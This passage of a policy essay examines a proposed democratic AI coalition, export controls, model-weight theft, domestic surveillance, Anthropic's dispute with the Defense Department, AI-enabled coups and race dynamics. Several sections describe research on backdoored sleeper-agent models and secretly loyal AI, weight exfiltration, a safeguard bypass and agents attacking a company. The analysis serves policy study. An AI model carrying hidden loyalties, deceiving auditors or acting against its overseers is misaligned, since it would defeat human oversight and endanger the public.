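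Members commit to very little. The founding declaration, which accompanies the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), is a short list of shared beliefs and intentions. The signatories will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, and recognise the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technologies. The declaration contains nothing about democracy, human rights or joint defence, so Kazakhstan could sign it without changing how it governs.

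On November 15, 2026, ten of the members went a little further in San Francisco, agreeing on a common way to identify the AI supply chain technologies and infrastructure they need to protect and proposing five working groups, as Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports. The ten included India, Qatar and the UAE, but not Taiwan, where TSMC is based, or any EU country, so the Netherlands, where ASML is based, was also absent.

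Pax Silica has little money so far. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, and in August it offered up to $50 million for a system to check cargo, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much Congress had approved for the fund, and could not confirm that anyone had received the Panama award. The Chinese state press still takes the group seriously. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls it "an exclusive small circle" and accuses it of blockading the supply chain.

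The American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department launched in October 2025, comes closer to the benefits that the entente strategy would offer. Under the program, American companies offer foreign buyers packages of chips, models and software. The selected companies get faster reviews of their export licences, priority for federal credit, and help from American diplomats, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026), an Atlantic Council brief, describes further plans to finance purchases, include partner countries' own AI companies in the packages, and send technical volunteers through the Peace Corps. These measures make American AI easier to buy, but they do not require the buyer's country to be democratic.

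The allied agreements on chip controls are informal. In January 2023 the United States reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan about chip-making machines, but the three governments never published it. The Dutch and the Japanese then issued their own rules, which each can change without the others' consent. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated export controls through a committee called COCOM, where any member could veto another's sale to the Soviet bloc. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has no such veto and still includes Russia. Even COCOM did not stop a Japanese and a Norwegian company from secretly selling the Soviet Union equipment in the early 1980s that could make quieter submarine propellers.

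| Part of the entente | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the supply chain | Pax Silica | Binding duties and confirmed spending |
| Scale quickly | Private companies, with some Gulf money | A joint programme |
| Deny rivals chips | American, Dutch and Japanese rules | A body that decides on licences together |
| Military superiority | National programmes, and some joint research through NATO and AUKUS | A shared plan for using AI to achieve it |
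| Share the benefits | The AI Exports Program | Large-scale aid, and any link to democracy |
| Bargain with the remaining rivals | Nothing | The offer itself |

Amodei wants coalition members to coordinate mandatory testing of the most capable AI models, but the existing group, Pax Silica, is moving away from that plan. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a Pax Silica statement committing them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

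### What members could receive

A coalition could give members access to models, chips to run them on, medicines that AI helps discover, or money. Some of these are easier for the coalition to take back than others.

Access to a model is the easiest benefit to withdraw, because the model runs on the developer's computers or a cloud company's. Chips are harder to withdraw because the member country already has them. The supplier can still refuse to repair or replace them, and they soon become too old for training frontier models. The coalition can't take back the knowledge of how to make a medicine once a country has it.

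Medicines may be the most valuable thing AI produces for people in poor countries, but a democracy that withheld a malaria vaccine from a country because its government sided with China would be punishing the patients. Amodei hoped in his 2024 essay that AI's health benefits would reach the whole developing world, but then they couldn't also be a reward for joining the coalition.

The cost of sharing could be high. Suppose the coalition gave each of 50 million people in a poor country 100,000 tokens a day, enough for several long conversations or a little programming. At $1 per million tokens, the daily bill would be

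50 million × 100,000 ÷ 1 million × $1 = $5 million,

or about $1.8 billion a year. The entire Pax Silica fund, which is for minerals, factories and chip supplies, would pay for 50 days.

Governments may want help building their own AI capacity more than free conversations with AI. Before a United Nations meeting on AI in 2026, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity means trained engineers, local data centres and models that work in local languages, all of which a country keeps if it falls out with the provider.

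### Chips for Peace

The most carefully worked-out version of the bargain is by Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI. O'Keefe published it three months before Amodei's first essay. Under Chips for Peace, each member would make three commitments:

1. to regulate frontier AI at home, so that models meet common standards against catastrophic risks;
2. to share the benefits, especially with countries in the Global South that would otherwise gain little;
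3. to help keep dangerous AI out of the hands of non-members, through security for models and controls on chips and cloud computing.

The benefits compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the controls stop outsiders from getting ahead by ignoring the rules. O'Keefe lists benefits that recipient countries could choose from, including cheap access to models, help adapting them, reserved compute, training and cash. These countries would help design the scheme from the beginning.

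A central organisation would publish standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would inspect members. Members would also review one another, as countries already do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to frontier chips and software.

Unlike the entente, O'Keefe's proposal includes no plan for military superiority and leaves open whether only democracies could join. Governments have little reason to accept inspections if they expect the coalition to use its lead against them, so dropping the military threat may make the offer of shared benefits more attractive.

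O'Keefe also acknowledges weaknesses in the plan. Benefits have to be generous enough to attract members, but a country that received chips or a copy of a model could leave and keep them. The plan works best if private companies build most frontier AI and governments regulate them honestly, but governments may go easy on their own military projects or national champions. He suggests procedures to "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", and two years later the most powerful prospective member did act unilaterally.

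### What happened with Atoms for Peace

Amodei and O'Keefe take Atoms for Peace as a model. On December 8, 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers hand over uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but the great powers never gave it much uranium. The United States instead supplied reactors, fuel and training through separate agreements with dozens of countries, and the agency became known mainly for its inspections.

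In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water to run it. India promised to use them for peaceful purposes but accepted no international inspections. It then built a plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, and on May 18, 1974, it exploded a device made with that plutonium. The Indian government called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion", so by its own account it had kept its promise.

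Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the supplier countries formed a group to tighten their export rules. India kept the reactor, the plutonium and the scientists, and it tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their main restriction because the United States, which wanted India as a partner, urged them to. India is now a member of Pax Silica.

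Political scientists disagree about how typical India was. Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements and found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that countries with nuclear power had rarely gone on to build a bomb, partly because a weapons programme put their foreign supplies at risk. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s.

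Some of this applies to AI. A promise of peaceful use means little unless the agreement specifies what it forbids, and peaceful use is even harder to define for AI, because a model that can help repair software can also help attack it. A coalition that needs a member's energy or its help against China may also forgive a breach, as the suppliers forgave India.

The AI supplier is in a stronger position than the reactor supplier in one respect. The Canadian reactor ran for 50 years, whereas a coalition member that relies on a foreign model needs the supplier's permission every day. The supplier can therefore enforce its conditions quickly, but the member is also exposed to the supplier's mistakes and changes of mind.

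### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. It understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and replied that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a bypass.

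The Commerce Department withdrew the order on June 30, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic then restored Fable 5 worldwide. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

Foreign users thus lost the two models completely and without notice. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had lost Fable 5. Anthropic's other models kept working, so many of these users could probably have managed with a weaker one for two and a half weeks. People using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own networks had more to lose, because attackers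 didn't stop in the meantime.

Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argued in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, because American users lost the models too. But a hospital choosing software for the next ten years cares more about whether it could lose access in the future, and the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw it, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). An industry source told Axios that foreign customers would now find it harder to commit to American AI.

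Europe stayed aligned with the United States despite the shutdown. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on June 25, while the models were still unavailable. Its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), presented the step as a contribution to Europe's own technological sovereignty. The declaration is not binding, so signing it required little of the Commission.

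Allied officials used to trust the United States more. *Collaborating with allies to shape the trajectory of artificial intelligence*, a CSET memo by Imbrie and Fedasiuk from around 2020, cites a survey of officials from more than a dozen allied and partner countries. Eighty per cent said their country considered the United States a reliable partner on AI.

*The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, 2026), a RAND study published a week after the models returned, finds that the United States and Europe talk, trade and do research together reasonably well but have no strategic partnership on AI. Giambertoni uses the term to mean a formal, lasting arrangement that gives each side something it could not easily get alone and protects it from short-term political changes. She considers European scepticism about depending on America a "legitimate response to accumulated asymmetry".

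Giambertoni compared four possible futures, which differ in how open the best models are and in whether general or specialised AI makes most of the money. Two kinds of cooperation looked worthwhile in all four: making each side's AI tests and standards compatible, and strengthening the supply of lithography machines. She supports the controls on ASML's sales to China but warns that they reduce the revenue available for research on which American AI hardware depends. A coalition might have to replace some of that money.

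### What smaller powers propose instead

Some European politicians want to build their own. On June 3, nine days before the order, the European Commission proposed laws to expand Europe's chip and cloud industries, aiming to triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years. That means growing about 17 to 25 per cent a year. Newer chips would do more computing with the same electricity, but the compute used to train frontier models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so Europe would still fall further behind.

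Britain set a precedent for developing a strategic technology without American help. British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, but in 1946 the US Congress banned the sharing of nuclear secrets even with allies. Britain tested its own bomb six years later. However, it already had many of the necessary experts, while Europe has one well-known developer of large models, the French company Mistral, whose models lag behind the American ones.

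The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warns that putting American data centres on French soil would not prevent another cut-off. It recommends that Europe reserve some of its public compute for frontier research and that governments favour European suppliers when they buy. Nolan reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool its compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Nolan also reports that Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, doubted that matching the American frontier was worth the cost and preferred smaller, more efficient models.

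Scott and Pan, writing before the order, offer Washington a compromise. They call for an "allied AI stack", in which partners supply some of the chips, models and software and help write the standards. They also want the United States to agree on plans for keeping services running in a crisis.

Smaller members have some leverage, but it works slowly. An American official can have a model switched off in an evening. If the Netherlands withheld lithography machines, it would hurt American AI over several years and ASML immediately.

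China's offer to these countries is simpler. Its companies publish many of their models as open weights. Although these models may be a few months behind the frontier and may avoid questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, a ministry that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever Beijing or Washington decides.

### Protecting model weights from theft

An ally would be safest from a cut-off if it held its own copy of the American model, but the coalition would then have to protect that copy. A model's weights, or trained parameters, are just a large file. If a model has a trillion parameters of one byte each, the file is one terabyte, and a thief could copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If the data centre limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take about nine days and the centre would have a better chance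 of noticing it.

In RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing employees to tampering with equipment before delivery. They concluded that protecting weights against the most capable states would take much more investment. A theft would also undo much of the effect of export controls, because the thief would get the trained model without needing the chips to train it.

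Each additional site gives a thief another chance. Suppose that every site holding the weights has a 2 per cent chance of losing them in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

- 1 site: 2 per cent;
- 5 sites: 1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 10 per cent;
- 25 sites, one for each Pax Silica signatory: 1 − 0.98^25 ≈ 40 per cent.

The real figure could be worse, since a foreign intelligence service would look for the least careful member. More members also mean more people to vet. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, had come to Los Alamos with the British team.

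The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule dealt with this by limiting who could store the weights of the most capable closed models. Outside the United States, only companies headquartered in the most trusted countries could do so, and only in data centres that met strict security standards, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. Everyone else would have used the models over the internet. Remote access is the easiest arrangement to secure, but it failed foreign users in June.

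A coalition could reduce the conflict by giving allies an older model to keep in reserve. The IAEA has kept a similar reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan since 2019. Countries that have followed the inspection rules can buy from it if their normal supplies break down. A year-old model in an allied data centre would keep hospitals and ministries working if the ally lost access to newer models. If Chinese models are about seven months behind the American ones, Beijing would gain little by stealing a year-old model, though criminals might still benefit from it.

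## Preventing the same abuses inside democracies

A government that gets powerful AI to defend itself against other countries can also use it against its own citizens. Software that sorts intercepted Russian messages can sort domestic ones, and drones used to hunt enemy soldiers can follow protesters. Democracies have laws and courts to prevent such abuses, but they also depend on officials and soldiers who may refuse an order, and AI could replace many of those people.

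South Korea, a likely member of any AI coalition, depended on its soldiers' restraint when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on December 3, 2024, and sent troops to the parliament building. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, so enough lawmakers got inside to vote 190 to 0 against the decree, and Yoon withdrew it about six hours after he issued it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it partly credited the passive conduct of the soldiers and police. Machines that carried out the president's orders at full speed might have sealed the building before anyone could vote.

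### Amodei's rule

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he fears might use powerful AI to seize power. Democracies with advanced AI come second, ahead of AI companies such as his own. He proposes that democracies use AI for national defence in every way that doesn't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

Amodei treats using AI for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda as always wrong. Both weaken voters' control over their government, because people who fear being watched are less likely to organise, and a government that can shape everyone's opinions has little to fear from an election.

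Amodei finds autonomous weapons and strategic decision-making harder to judge. A country under attack from a drone swarm may need a swarm of its own, and an AI adviser that helps a president deter an invasion could also help him outmanoeuvre the courts. He mainly fears "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", which would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee such systems directly.

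The rule is vague because democracies and autocracies already do many of the same things, such as spying abroad and keeping secrets from their citizens. Applying the rule requires deciding which features make a government autocratic. A reasonable answer is that an autocracy uses power on people who can't find out about it, challenge it in court or vote the government out.

### Buying everyone's location

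Many phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers buy and resell the records. Suppose a democratic government bought a month of records for 100 million phones. The records would contain no names, but the place where a phone stays overnight is usually its owner's home. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues found that knowing where someone was at four points in time was enough to single out 95 per cent of the 1.5 million people in a set of phone records.

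The government could then have a language model write a profile of each person, covering where they worship, which protests they attend and whom they meet. If each profile took 2,000 tokens at $1 per million, the whole set would cost

100 million × 2,000 ÷ 1 million × $1 = $200,000.

Analysts who spent half an hour on each profile would need 50 million hours, about a month's work for more than 300,000 people.

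Amodei's rule forbids this because the government would be judging the loyalties of people it had no reason to suspect, as the police do with the risk scores in Xinjiang. The rule would allow an intelligence service to buy location records for phones at a Russian army base. It would also allow detectives, with a judge's approval, to ask which phones were near a bombing in the hour before it.

A harder case is an agency that buys the whole dataset to look for foreign spies and promises to search for nothing else. The promise may be sincere, but a later government could break it with a single new prompt. It would be safer to leave the data with the broker and let the agency see only the results of court-approved searches.

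### What American law covers

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the government to get a warrant before it searches places or communications that people reasonably expect to be private. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company.

That case concerned records the police had forced a company to hand over. Some agencies have concluded that they don't need a warrant for records they buy. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it held this view and that its staff had searched purchased data on Americans' phones five times in two and a half years. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act to close this gap, but the Senate never voted on it. An agency that profiled 100 million Americans from purchased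 data could therefore argue that it was obeying the law.

Recordings made in public are another gap. Amodei thinks the government could probably record every conversation on the street without violating the Constitution, and have AI transcribe them and work out people's loyalties. Courts may be stricter than he expects. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore police programme in which planes photographed most of the city for up to 12 hours a day. Each photograph showed only what anyone overhead could see, but the judges held that police needed a warrant to use the collection to follow people's movements. The vote was 8 to 7, and the decision binds courts in only five states.

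Other laws help a little. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how Americans exercise their right to free speech, but it makes an exception for authorised law enforcement. People also struggle to challenge secret programmes in court. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a case against one because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had probably intercepted their messages.

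These protections do little for foreigners abroad, including the citizens of allies. Amodei's red line covers only domestic surveillance, so two coalition members could each profile the other's population and exchange the results without crossing it.

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI. Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or stopping a terrorist attack, and police normally need approval from a court or another independent authority first. Moscow's use of metro cameras to stop protesters would break this rule. But the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). American law has no comparable list of banned uses, but it doesn't exempt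 national security so broadly either. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to wiretap Americans even when it says a domestic group threatens national security.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that when Amodei published his rule, critics pointed to Anthropic's contract with the US Defense Department. A month later, the company and the department broke with each other over two of the uses he had written about. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, which are mostly undisputed.

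Anthropic already allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked for terms that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that existing law had not anticipated AI's surveillance capabilities, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. The weapons ban therefore depended on the limits of current models and could change if a better model were developed.

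Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either ban. It could not see the department's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model after delivering it.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3, he formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Challenges under each law go to a court in a different place, so Anthropic sued in both.

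In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not given the company a chance to respond first. The law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government also kept discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos Preview.

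The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, ruled the other way on September 25, two to one. The law it applied covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic couldn't switch off a delivered model, but it shaped each new version's behaviour through training, and the department would need new versions. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, concluding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions.

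Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor that openly enforced its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar argument. Suppliers who have watched a competitor lose its military business do have a reason not to set limits at all.

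The two rulings can both stand because they interpret different laws. The department may keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, while Lin's order blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. A win might now bring Anthropic little military business. Constantin reports that by September the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers. Constantin also reports that in June Trump had barred suppliers from disabling or modifying models without the government's approval if the military depends on them.

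### Who should decide what is lawful

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces fight, "not unelected tech executives". This argument is serious because nobody elected Amodei, and the head of another company might refuse a military request for worse reasons, such as protecting sales in a hostile country.

The government also had the practical worry that an officer facing incoming missiles couldn't wait for Anthropic to approve an exception by phone. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in a December 2025 meeting that the department could call them in real time if it needed one. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military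 uses.

In February, according to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that work without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed about very little in practice, though much depends on which surveillance counts as illegal. If an agency may lawfully buy the location records of 100 million Americans, a contract for "all lawful uses" would let it use Claude to profile them.

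The government's case is strongest against a supplier that wants to make decisions during an operation, and weaker against one that writes limits into a contract, because the government can read those limits beforehand and reject them. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break.

That also shows that a single company's refusal does little to protect citizens, since the government can usually find another supplier. Congress could protect them better by requiring a warrant for purchased data and setting rules for autonomous weapons, because these laws would bind every supplier and agency. Legislation would also answer Hegseth's objection, because members of Congress are elected too. Amodei has said he would support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment.

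### AI-enabled coups

Surveillance can help a government stay in power illegitimately, but a small group with control of advanced AI might also take power directly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research group Forethought, argue that this could happen even in an established democracy. Coups have always needed the help of many people, or at least their willingness to stand aside. Suppose a plot requires 20 commanders, each with a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is

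0.9^20 ≈ 0.12.

If copies of one AI model replaced the commanders, they would probably all respond the same way. A president who knew the model would obey could be almost certain that all 20 would. Human commanders also influence one another, so the real difference would be smaller, but the plotter would no longer have to persuade anyone.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which advanced AI could make a coup easier:

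1. A head of state or military leader replaces people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him.
2. Someone inside an AI company or government project secretly trains models to serve him, and the models behave normally until he needs them.
3. A few people have exclusive access to much better AI than anyone else and use its skill in hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy to gain power.

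The danger of secret loyalty has some experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Ordinary tests before deployment could miss such a loyalty if they never included the trigger.

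To prevent openly loyal armies, Davidson and colleagues want governments to set rules against using AI for coups, make military AI obey the law, and ensure that no one person controls enough of it to seize power. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a flaw or hidden loyalty in one model doesn't affect every system. They recommend audits and strong security around training to guard against secret loyalties. Such audits can work, but auditors need extensive access to the model and its training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden goal. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the goal, while the team that could only question the model did not.

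Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects disclose what their models can do and give several parties access to them, so that no official or executive has exclusive access to the best AI. A legislature with an equally capable model could, for instance, examine an emergency decree within minutes.

Sharing AI models conflicts with other parts of the entente strategy. Each extra copy of a model gives foreign spies another chance to steal it, and a government racing China has reasons to concentrate its chips and researchers in one secret project. Davidson and colleagues advise against centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. A coalition could let legislators and courts use a model on secure computers without giving them the weights, but whoever ran the computers could still cut off their access.

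Military AI would have to be trained to recognise and refuse illegal orders, but under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier that trained a model to refuse orders the government considered lawful could count as a supply chain risk. Congress would probably have to require the safeguard for it to work. Even then, a model might wrongly refuse a lawful order in battle. Requiring a human officer to approve the use of force would be simpler but slower.

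No one has yet attempted a coup of this kind, and the analysis assumes AI that could replace most of an army or civil service. Ukraine's swarms of eight drones are nowhere near that capable. But rules on who may command such AI will be easier to pass before any leader has it.

### When the democracies are weakening

Dividing the world into democracies and autocracies makes the entente strategy sound simpler than it is. Amodei himself admits that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates political systems, has for several years classed India as an "electoral autocracy", a country that holds elections without enough freedom for them to be fair. India rejects the label and is a member of Pax Silica. In the United States, which would lead the coalition, a federal judge has found that the government illegally punished an AI company for its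 criticism. A country could join as a democracy, receive powerful AI and stop being democratic within a few years.

Amodei argues that democratic governments still offer the best chance of resisting AI-powered repression. He compares them to an immune system, which people need even though it can attack the body. The American response to FBI abuses is good historical evidence for this view. Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI secretly spied on and sabotaged civil rights and anti-war groups, and it sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. After activists stole files from an FBI office and gave them to newspapers, a Senate committee investigated, and in 1978 Congress required court orders for intelligence wiretaps inside the country. These checks came too late for many victims, but Uyghurs have had no comparable way to stop the surveillance in Xinjiang.

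Anthropic's case also supports Amodei's answer. The company sued the government, won a court order against the president's ban within a month and continued to criticise official policy. A Chinese company that refused the People's Liberation Army could not expect to be able to do the same.

But AI could weaken the checks that make democratic power safer. The FBI's abuses and the NSA's mass spying became public through stolen or leaked files, and if AI lets an agency employ fewer people, fewer people can leak. So the argument that checked power is safer supports arming democracies only while the checks keep up with the technology.

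A coalition could base membership on specific checks on government power rather than a country's reputation as a democracy. It could ask whether the government needs a warrant to buy personal data, whether courts can overrule it on national security, and whether legislators can inspect its military AI. The United States would probably fail on purchased data. The evidence on its courts is mixed, since Lin overruled the administration while the D.C. Circuit largely deferred to it. A coalition that depends on American chips and models would find it very hard to apply this test to the United States.

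## Whether seeking superiority makes the race more dangerous

Even a coalition that never abused its own citizens could do great harm if its pursuit of a lead rushed everyone into building AI that nobody could control. Max Tegmark made this objection in *The Hopium Wars* in October 2024, the same month Amodei published the entente proposal.

### The "suicide race"

Tegmark argues that if the West adopts the entente strategy, China will almost certainly race too, and that both sides will then cut corners on safety to get ahead. Because researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, whoever builds it first will probably lose control of it.

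Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both lose massively if either one finishes. The United States gained from having the first atomic bomb because a bomb does nothing until someone uses it. An AI that escaped its makers' control would threaten them as much as their rivals, so they would gain nothing by building it first.

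Most of the argument depends on Tegmark's pessimism about control, because the contest is an ordinary arms race if developers can control what they build. He thought most AI safety work had trained models not to produce harmful text, which is different from training them not to have harmful goals. He also expected the first AGI to be a language model connected to memory, tools and other software, and considered research on controlling such systems extremely primitive. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan.

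In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that people could lose control of AI, but not that they probably will. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice, with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This answers Tegmark's pessimism about control but makes his worry about developers cutting corners more pressing, because if safety depends on care, it also depends on whether competitors leave one another time to be careful.

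American politicians regularly cite China as a reason not to regulate AI. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China through innovation and not burden developers with "European style regulations". In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

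Coxon complained about American companies, which would compete with each other even if China had no AI industry. The entente strategy gives these companies a patriotic reason not to slow down, though it did not create their rivalry. Amodei told ChinaTalk that people who oppose AI laws because China would "jump ahead" are "absolutely correct" about that danger.

### Building only tools

Tegmark's alternative is to build only "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. It could discover medicines, drive cars and teach children. Each country would set safety standards for it, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Before building AGI, a company would have to show quantitatively that it could control the system. For comparison, Tegmark cites jet engines, which fail less than once in a million hours.

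The plan can start without trust between the United States and China. A Chinese government that expected to lose control of AGI would have a selfish reason to ban it at home, whatever the Americans did. Tegmark expects that once both countries had such rules, they would press the rest of the world to adopt them.

But the plan works only if both governments are as pessimistic as Tegmark. A government that thought the risk was small, or suspected that its rival thought so, would have a reason to keep going. Another problem is that an AI that might escape can't be tested repeatedly, as jet engines are, by running it for millions of hours and counting the failures.

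Tools have also become harder to distinguish from AGI since 2024. Companies now sell agents that work alone for hours and write much of the code for their successors. Such an agent is a tool as long as it obeys, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though they were supposed to be tools. If a country banned AGI but allowed tools for AI research, those tools would speed up the development of AGI.

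### A model of cutting corners

The best-known mathematical model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), predates today's language models. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

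A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e is their enmity towards the winner. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If all choose the same safety level, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount x gains about x/μ in its chance of winning, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds x to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

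s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, or s = μ ÷ (e × n),

with s never above 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. If enmity falls by half, both teams choose complete safety.

The formulas for all three cases that Armstrong and colleagues considered give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

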